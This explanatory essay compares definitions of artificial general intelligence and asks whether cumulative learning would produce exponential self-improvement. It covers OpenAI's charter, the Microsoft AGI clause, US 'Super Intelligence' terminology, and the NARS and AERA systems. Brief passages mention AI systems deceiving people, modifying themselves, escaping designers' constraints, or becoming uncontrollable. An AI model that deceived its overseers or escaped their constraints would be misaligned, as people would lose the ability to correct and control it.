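# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions, and whether a system that learns cumulatively would improve itself exponentially

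## What the terms mean and what the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad cognitive ability at about human level or above. Definitions differ on how much ability is required, and people disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Many descriptions also present AGI as a highly autonomous system that reasons and keeps building on what it learns. They contrast it with generative models, which are trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images or code, and whose training ends before anyone uses them. The language models that ChatGPT runs on are an example. Some people also predict that a system that learns cumulatively would improve itself at an exponential rate or faster. Evidence for this prediction need not support the description of AGI, or the reverse.

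### The origin of the term

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper in which Mark Gubrud worried about arms races between states whose factories could copy themselves. Advanced AI mattered to his argument because people limit the pace of weapons production more than materials do. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to fight. So he defined AGI as AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and replace a human mind in almost any part of industry or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

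Later in the paper, Gubrud discussed how such systems might help engineer their own improvement and set off an "explosion of intelligence". He treated this as a possible consequence of AGI, not as part of its definition. The idea dates back at least to a 1964 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The blogger jefftk (2026) discusses Good's paper in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

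The term spread through a book on AI with broad abilities that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. They feared that their working title, "Real AI", would cause too much controversy. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee. The book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the name. He and Pennachin had rejected "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about "general", since every real system handles some problems better than others.

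Companies then adopted the term and changed its meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, where Legg now works, uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A Google definition quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) refers to a machine's ability to "understand or learn" any intellectual task that a person can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition that stresses measurable task performance rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. METR's overview *AGI* includes a financial definition, which sets the threshold at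 $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's definition includes autonomy but not learning, RAND's leaves out autonomy, Google's includes learning, and none of the definitions includes self-improvement.

This looseness affects public claims about AGI. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than any person at a narrow task, while the first large language models could do many tasks, but not very well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with language models because of their breadth. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher,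 thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less data. A generative model could also be an AGI, since "generative model" describes how developers make a system and "AGI" describes what the system can do.

### How a generative model is made and used

Today's generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights start random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. A language model's task is to predict the next word of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised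 chips.

Post-training then adjusts the same weights. Developers train the model on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct.

After release, the weights normally stay fixed. The model computes each response from the weights, which are the same for every user, and from the context, which is the text and other data available to it during the request, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Telling a chatbot that it did well changes the context but not the weights. Products such as Claude can still bring up facts from earlier chats because the surrounding software keeps notes in a separate database and copies the relevant ones into the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to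 learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because training a model on something new tends to damage its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also corrupt a model that changed with every conversation. Companies instead retrain or fine-tune their models from time to time and release the result, so capabilities accumulate only when the developer runs another round of training.

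One exception is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers and learns continuously from more than 400 million requests a day (Dwarkesh Patel, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*). It learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this for all its users together. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and had an openly available model edit its own weights (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions.

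### Autonomy, reasoning, learning and self-improvement

Suppose a building firm hires a clerk to pay its suppliers, and another firm gives the same work to a language model that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones.

**Autonomy** is how far a system can pursue a goal without a person supplying or checking the steps. On the clerk's first day, her manager tells her which invoice to open and what to compare it with. Some weeks later, he just asks her to get everyone paid by Friday. A model can take on the same instruction if it has a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can keep between steps. Engineers call the combination an agent. Autonomy does not require lasting learning, since an agent might work all week without supervision and keep nothing from it for the next week.

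**Reasoning** here means working through intermediate steps to an answer that was not available at the start. For example, a clerk who receives an invoice that matches no order might work out that the supplier has merged two deliveries. Many current models write out a series of steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out steps answered "sugar cube" and justified it poorly. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. AI systems have since solved much harder problems. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, among the results of 2026.

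**Cumulative learning** is continually integrating new information into one body of knowledge without damaging what is already there, so that later learning builds on earlier learning. The clerk notices that one supplier merges deliveries, then that it does so at the end of each quarter, and then she understands why the March accounts never balance. The model might work this out on Monday and have to work it out again on Tuesday. Dwarkesh repeats a common remark among employers that new staff take six months or more to become net productive. Much of what they lack at first is this kind of local knowledge.

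Notes can help an AI agent. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, the current method is to store them as text files and insert them into the agent's context when they seem relevant, whereas an ideal digital worker might have its weights updated every night. People disagree about how much this difference matters. Optimists think a context long enough to hold six months of work could make weight updates unnecessary. Dwarkesh doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and then leave notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either.

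**Recursive self-improvement** means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. The clerk would be doing something comparable if she rewrote the course that trains new clerks, so that the next group became better than she is and improved the course again. Getting faster at invoices would not count. A model with fixed weights can take part by writing better training software, which benefits its successor but leaves the model itself unchanged.

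### The five statements inside the claim

With these terms in place, the claim that AGI would learn cumulatively and therefore improve itself exponentially comes apart into five statements:

1. AGI acts autonomously.
2. It reasons about new problems.
3. It accumulates what it learns.
4. This accumulation makes it better at improving AI.
5. Each improvement makes the next at least as quick.

The first three describe a kind of system, while the last two are predictions about AI research and need their own evidence. Even the step from (3) to (4) can fail, because what a system accumulates may be irrelevant to AI research. The clerk could learn everything about her suppliers and still not know how to improve the training course.

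In statement (5), "an improvement" also has to mean the same proportional step each time, such as a doubling. Otherwise, a system that added the same fixed amount every year would satisfy the statement without growing exponentially.

The clerk's case shows that (5) does not follow from (3). Suppose she forgets nothing and everything she learns builds on what she already knew. She handles 10 invoices an hour when she starts, 20 after one month, 25 after two and 27.5 after three, with each month's gain half the size of the last. Her learning is cumulative throughout, but although her speed doubles in the first month, it never doubles again to 40, because it always stays below 30. Keeping old knowledge prevents losses but does not determine how hard the next gain will be.

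Genewein and colleagues note that repeated self-improvement often levels off in real systems too, citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. They describe two opposing tendencies in AI research as a whole: AI speeds up research, but further advances may require more and more research effort. The outcome depends on which tendency grows faster, which is hard to measure early on.

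(5) does not depend on (3) either. A series of models with fixed weights could each help build a better successor faster than the last, with the accumulated knowledge stored in research code, experimental records and the training of the next model. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. Researchers can measure this without first deciding whether any single model learns cumulatively.

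### What exponential growth means

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Both columns below start at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 |

The linear column doubles by year 1, then again by years 3, 7 and 15, so its doublings take one, two, four and eight years. Every doubling in the exponential column takes one year.

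Exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. It also matters which quantity is growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, investment in AI hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. That is very fast exponential growth, and it happened without AGI. Ability also grows exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but it grows only linearly if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before.

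Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called singular growth, and in the model it reaches infinity at a finite date, though real processes run into limits before then. In statement (5), "as quick" gives exponential growth and "quicker" gives faster-than-exponential growth.

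The difference matters for catastrophic risk because people need time to test AI systems and build safeguards. If each improvement speeds up the next, systems could become far more capable between rounds of testing, which would make it easier to lose control of them with no clear way to regain it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic has told prospective investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

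## OpenAI's definition: autonomous systems that outperform humans at valuable work

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a charter of its principles, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A contract worth billions of dollars later relied on this definition. It is harder to test than it looks, because each phrase can be read in several ways, and a system could meet the definition on one reading and fail it on another.

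### What each phrase leaves open

The charter doesn't say how to measure "highly autonomous". One possible measure is the length of the tasks a system can finish without help, which researchers track as its time horizon. Another is how much it decides for itself. A payroll program can run untouched for years without making a real choice, whereas a system that plans a factory's production makes hundreds of choices and may still need a person to check it every hour. The phrase could also refer either to what a system is able to do or to what its owners allow. If an agent could pay a building firm's suppliers on its own, but the bank won't release any money until a person approves it, the agent is highly autonomous only in the first sense.

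Whether a system "outperforms humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. The average adult can't draw up a contract or read an X-ray, so outperforming the average adult at these tasks means little. Outperforming the world's best surgeon is more than any hospital requires of its staff. The answer also depends on how performance is measured. A translation system might make slightly more mistakes than a professional translator but finish in seconds for a few cents, and many customers would choose it. Professionals also now use AI, so a system that outperforms an accountant working alone may do worse than an accountant using last year's version of the same system.

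"Most economically valuable work" is harder still, because there are several ways to count work. Imagine a town with 60 builders and carers who earn $30,000 a year each, and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each. An AI that outperformed only the office workers would cover 40% of the jobs but 57% of the pay, because office workers earn $2.4 million of the town's $4.2 million in wages. Whether that is "most" work depends on whether we count jobs or pay. It also matters a lot whether physical work counts, because if it does, AGI may need robots.

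The value of work also changes once machines can do it. In 1800 most people farmed, and tractors, combine harvesters and other machines now outperform humans at most of that work. Judged against the jobs of 1800, these machines go a long way towards meeting the second half of the definition. Farming is now a small part of rich economies, partly because machines made food cheap. If AI shrank office work's share of the economy in the same way, "most economically valuable work" might come to mean the work AI still did badly. Any test of the definition therefore has to specify which year's jobs it uses.

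Because OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, a thousand specialised programs, one for each trade, might together meet it by outperforming people at most work, even if none of them was general.

The definition doesn't require learning or self-improvement. Models with fixed weights would satisfy it if they did the work well enough, even if they forgot each job after finishing it. Learning might still be necessary in practice. If new staff need six months to become useful, as employers tell Dwarkesh, a system that can't pick up local knowledge may never outperform human workers.

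The link to self-improvement is weaker. AI research is economically valuable work, but it is a tiny part of the economy, so a system could outperform people at most work and still be bad at AI research. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at nearly everything else would not be AGI under the charter, though it could speed up AI progress more than a system that met the definition.

OpenAI has not always used this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention autonomy or work.

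### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The programmer Simon Willison traces this condition through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract used the charter's definition with one small change, from "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The singular rules out the thousand specialised programs but leaves the other questions open. Willison remarks that an agreement that depends on knowing when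 AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given its investors. According to The Decoder, the condition supplemented the charter's wording. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked distant.

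Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on much besides what a system can do. An AI that outperformed people at every job might still fail the test if rival companies had equally good systems and competition kept prices near cost. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights at least until OpenAI could pay them in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion invested. The profit test also left room for argument, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, not to profits already earned.

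In October 2025 the companies gave the final decision to a group of experts. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel would have to verify the declaration. A great deal depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed.
- Microsoft would lose its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at the same moment, or in 2030 if that came first.
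- Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI, although it would keep a licence to models and products, including any built after AGI, through 2032.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

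Two months later they removed the problem by making the payments independent of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity in return for certainty, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

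OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most money at stake in the definition, tried the charter's wording, a profit figure and a panel, then agreed to a deal that depended on none of them. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, this did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. OpenAI also seems to rely on the term less than it did. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the company's new principles, published in the same month as the amended deal, put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

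### "Super Intelligence" in US law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence or automate parts of it. The government had not yet settled on a new meaning when it changed the term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

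For now, though, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", because the order borrows an existing statute's definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets that description. Most people who write about AI use "superintelligence" for systems that would surpass even AGI, but the order uses it for all AI.

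The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of current systems. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and list the laws that would need amending. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public. Only Congress can change the statute, and the borrowed definition stays in force until Congress or a later presidential order changes it.

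Arnold & Porter notes that a new definition, if broader or narrower, would change which products fall under the laws that now refer to artificial intelligence. In public, Trump has shown more interest in the term than in its definition. In late November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

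Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that uses nearly the same word for something quite different. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI would only have to match human performance to qualify, the ban would cover much of what others call AGI. The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor characteristics", which include the abilities to deceive people and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter doesn't mention self-modification, but the bill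 treats it as a warning sign that would justify banning a system before it reached superintelligence.

Within a single week, politicians in Washington used the word for both spam filters and machines that could overthrow the government. They also differ over autonomy. A 2025 Senate bill describes superintelligence partly as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, whereas the main test in the Sanders–Casar bill is based only on cognitive performance.

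### Whether autonomy belongs in the definition

AI researchers have the same disagreement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, considers autonomy essential. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. By this definition, AlphaFold is not AGI, because it predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can do little else. Neither is a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only drives, or a chatbot, which may be able to answer questions on nearly every subject but does nothing until a person types one.

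Aguirre argues that a system with all three properties could replace people instead of helping them, and would be very hard to control. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to use as a tool. He therefore wants developers to build powerful tools that don't combine all three, so his definition also describes what he hopes nobody will build.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes autonomy out. Morris and her co-authors, who include Shane Legg, grade systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The performance scale compares a system with people:

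| Level | Name | Performance |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In 2023 Morris and her colleagues classified AI systems as narrow or general and gave each a level within its category. They placed AlphaFold at level 5 among narrow systems and ChatGPT at level 1 among general ones. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The levels specify which humans a system is compared with far more precisely than the charter does, although someone still has to choose the tasks.

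A separate scale describes how people use a system:

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work together as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task |
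| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously |

A system's levels on the two scales do not have to match. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can decide not to allow it. A hospital might have a system that diagnoses better than 99% of doctors but use it only when a doctor asks, which would put it at the virtuoso level for performance and the consultant level for autonomy.

One argument for keeping the scales apart is that, if the definition included permission to act, a system could become more or less of an AGI without itself changing. For example, the agent that pays the building firm's suppliers would become more of an AGI if the firm's bank dropped its approval rule.

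On the other hand, some autonomy is an ability. To run a project for three months, a system has to notice its own mistakes, recover from them and keep track of the project's goal. A system that needs a person to catch every error can't do this, even if its owners let it work alone. The charter's "highly autonomous" makes most sense as a requirement for this ability, since the rest of the sentence is also about what systems can do. Aguirre has good reason to care about permission too, because a capable system that has to wait for approval can do less damage than the same system acting alone.

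### How current systems measure up

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes fairly close to testing whether AI systems "outperform humans", as the charter puts it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks came from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Other experts compared an AI's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83%, and companies have since released stronger models.

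If "humans" means experienced professionals and "work" means tasks like these, the score is strong evidence that AI is at or near the charter's standard. But it counts ties, which are not outperformance, so it somewhat overstates how well the models meet that standard. The occupations involve working mostly at a computer, which leaves out builders and most of what carers do. Each task also comes with its instructions and files, much as the clerk's manager told her on her first day which invoice to open, so the tasks test very little of "highly autonomous".

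The experts also do all the judging, so a model never has to assess whether its own work is good enough to hand over. An employee who couldn't assess her own reports would need someone else to check them, even if most of them were good.

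## Cumulative learning as AGI researchers define it

OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning in its definition of AGI, but some university researchers make it central to theirs. For them, an AGI is a machine that can learn a wide range of tasks in many environments, so how it learns matters more than what it can already do. *Cumulative Learning* (2019), by Kristinn Thórisson, Jordi Bieger and colleagues, describes the kind of learning they think this requires. A cumulative learner uses "a unified body of knowledge to continually and recursively integrate new information" from many contexts. "Recursively" means that whatever the learner takes in becomes part of the knowledge it uses to take in the next thing, not that the learner redesigns itself.

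### What a cumulative learner has to do

Thórisson and colleagues say cumulative learning has 14 dimensions, although they list 15. They group these into memory management, timing and generality. Suppose a good tennis player takes up squash, which uses a soft ball and a small walled court.

Her memory has to store what happens, recall the right part at the right moment and drop what she no longer needs, such as the score of every practice game. The most important process in this group is old-new unification, which means fitting new information into existing knowledge so that the whole becomes simpler and more consistent. In tennis, she learned that a ball that gets past her is lost. In squash, the ball may bounce off the back wall and give her a second chance. She could keep one rule for each sport, but a single rule is more economical: a ball that gets past her is lost unless a wall sends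 it back. Replacing her old rule with this one also illustrates defeasibility, which means that more correct, useful or detailed knowledge replaces worse knowledge.

The timing dimensions cover how many things she can learn at once or in succession, how often she takes in new information, and how often she unifies it with the old. The ideal is always-on learning. She learns during matches as well as lessons, and can use something she noticed in the first game by the third. Thórisson and colleagues put ordinary neural networks at the other extreme, because these networks learn once and then only apply what they learned. She can also take in information at one time and unify it later. For example, she might notice a strange bounce on Monday and understand it only on Friday. An AI agent that saves text notes takes in information quickly but may never unify it with what it already knows.

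Generality includes the range of data a learner can use and whether it can apply knowledge gained for one purpose to another. It also includes what the researchers call inverse defeasibility, in which new information improves old knowledge. For example, a tennis player who takes up squash might learn to recover her position faster after each shot, which would improve her tennis. Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite, where learning squash would ruin her tennis.

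The researchers set no pass mark on any of these dimensions, so the definition is better for finding what a system lacks than for deciding whether it qualifies.

### How it differs from neighbouring fields

Several areas of machine learning study parts of this process:

| Field | What it studies | The tennis player's version |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Learning a known set of tasks together | She follows a fixed programme that trains both sports in the same months |
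| Transfer learning | Using knowledge of one task to learn another | Before her first squash lesson, a coach picks the tennis strokes she should keep |
| Lifelong or continual learning | Learning an unknown number of tasks in sequence | She finishes a tennis course, then a squash course, then whatever comes next |
| Cumulative learning | Continually unifying all new information into one body of knowledge | She learns whenever she plays, and nobody tells her which old lessons apply |

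The biggest difference is that research in the other fields usually assumes that someone tells the learner when a new task begins. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, and whether playing doubles, playing against a child or switching to squash counts as a new task. Outside the laboratory nobody labels these cases, so a learner has to work out for itself which of its knowledge is relevant. Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding point out in *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning* that in transfer learning a human programmer often makes that choice.

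Lifelong learning comes closest to cumulative learning, but many lifelong learning systems treat one task as finished before they start the next. Some learn only when something surprises them. A cumulative learner keeps unifying its knowledge even when it has no immediate use for the result.

### NARS: statements that never become certain

Thórisson and colleagues cite two systems intended to cover the full scope of their definition. They developed both systems, so the definition naturally suits the systems.

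Pei Wang of Temple University designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS stores knowledge as short statements, such as "a robin is a type of bird", and attaches two numbers to each. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. *Confidence* increases with the amount of evidence. By default, it is *w*/(*w* + 1) for *w* pieces of evidence, so nine pieces give a confidence of 0.9. It never reaches 1, so every statement stays open to revision.

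Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, works through an example. NARS starts with the statements that birds are animals, that robins are birds and that Tweety is a robin, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It deduces that Tweety is an animal, with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is worth 2.7 pieces of evidence. NARS then receives a report that Tweety is not an animal, with a confidence of 0.9, which is worth nine pieces. It pools the two:

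- Frequency = 2.7 / (2.7 + 9) = 0.23
- Confidence = 11.7 / (11.7 + 1) = 0.92

The evidence now mostly counts against Tweety being an animal. The contradiction also reduces support for the statements used in the deduction. For instance, the frequency of "Tweety is a robin" falls from 1 to 0.93. In NARS, a contradiction can change related knowledge, whereas a simple database would just store both claims. Wang regards this as both reasoning and learning, because each step is an inference that has a lasting effect on memory.

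NARS also forgets by design. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) explains that the system's memory has a fixed capacity and that each item has a priority based on its past usefulness and its relevance to the current situation. NARS uses low-priority items less often, and when it runs out of space it deletes the item with the lowest priority.

The demonstrations are small. In one, the researchers told NARS that Michael had sold a car and then become rich, and gave it the goal of becoming rich. NARS derived the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of only 0.28. The inference is poor, but the confidence is low because it rests on a single example, and examples of people who sold cars and stayed poor would count against the inference. In another demonstration, NARS learned that running away from a nearby wolf led to a good outcome. The researchers described each situation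 in a few sentences of a formal language. More recently, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) used a version of NARS to run and check the answers in a reasoning benchmark, which tests separate problems rather than a growing body of knowledge. The mechanism works on a handful of statements, but a working professional knows vastly more.

### AERA: small models that compete

The other system is the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), which Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues built to learn while it operates (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013). AERA stores knowledge as small models, potentially thousands of them, each linking a cause to an effect. It runs a model forwards to predict and backwards to find a way to reach a goal.

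The researchers illustrate this with a system learning which bus goes to Reykjavik University. A yellow number 19 goes there, and so does another yellow number 19 with a different licence plate. AERA creates a more general model in which the plate can take any value. A yellow number 14 and a yellow number 15 then don't go there, which is evidence that colour isn't enough to identify the right bus. If the general model keeps predicting well, AERA stops using the models tied to particular plates.

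When a prediction fails or AERA succeeds unexpectedly, it searches recent events for a possible cause and builds new models from what it finds. Many of these models are wrong, so AERA scores each one by dividing its correct predictions by its total predictions plus one. A model with two correct predictions out of two scores 0.67, while one with 98 out of 99 scores 0.98. If a model's score falls below a threshold, AERA stops relying on it but keeps checking its predictions in the background, so its score can recover. AERA deletes the model if its score falls below a second, lower threshold. It can also delete the least recently used models.

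Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA agent called S1 by letting it watch two people talk in a virtual version of a video call. In the first experiment, an interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. After about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, S1 could take either person's role without error. It had learned to take turns, to point while saying "there" and to work out what "it" referred to. In the second, the two people discussed recycling six objects, using a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 was not given a grammar, but after watching for about 20 hours it again made no mistakes when it took part.

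S1 learned to combine speech and gestures by watching, which was a substantial result for 2013. But its developers had already given it a lot, including commands for moving its hand, categories for what it perceived and goals such as pleasing the interviewer. Two of the developers also played the people it watched in the first experiment. Both experiments involved an interview about objects on a table, so they tested little of the "many contexts" in the definition. To test learning across contexts, the researchers would have had to teach S1 a very different task, see whether its earlier knowledge helped, and check whether it could still do the interviews. In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Thórisson wrote that machines capable of this kind of learning were still mostly at the "theoretical or blueprint stage".

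### Knowing more, learning faster and redesigning the learner

Nivel and colleagues call AERA's learning "recursive self-improvement", but the AERA agent S1 mainly demonstrated that it could gain knowledge. People often confuse gaining knowledge with two other kinds of progress.

A tennis player knows more when she learns a new shot. If she also learns that filming herself reveals mistakes, she can learn squash faster by filming herself from the first week. Thórisson and colleagues call this "learning to learn", which they define as using acquired knowledge to improve the ability to learn. Redesigning the learner would go further and change the mechanism that does the learning. The player would have to alter her brain, whereas an AI system could in principle replace its own learning algorithm.

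For the claim about exponential growth, only learning faster and redesigning the learner count as self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar distinction, that recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task.

Becoming a better learner is hard to distinguish from knowing more, because both can make a new skill quicker to learn. Suppose a tennis player needed 200 hours to reach club standard at tennis but only 80 at squash. She may have become a better learner, or her strokes may have carried over. Teaching her something unrelated, such as the piano, would help settle which. If she took as long as any other beginner, her tennis strokes probably explain why she learned squash faster. An AI system that masters each new programming language more quickly also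 needs to be tested on an unrelated task.

NARS and AERA mostly gain knowledge as they run, though both also adjust where they direct their effort. AERA, for instance, puts more effort into learning about things when its success rate has changed unexpectedly, but its developers wrote that rule. Sheikhlar and colleagues say that getting a system to choose a style of learning that suits the situation remains an open problem.

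Neither system redesigns its core. In NARS, the inference rules and the basic memory-management routines never change. Wang and colleagues consider more radical self-modification unrealistic, because a system with limited knowledge can't be sure that a change will help and may lack the computing resources to find out. They contrast their approach with proposals such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. AERA's designers also had a safety reason. They ruled out rewriting the part that manages the system's motivations, because doing so could let the system escape the constraints they had set.

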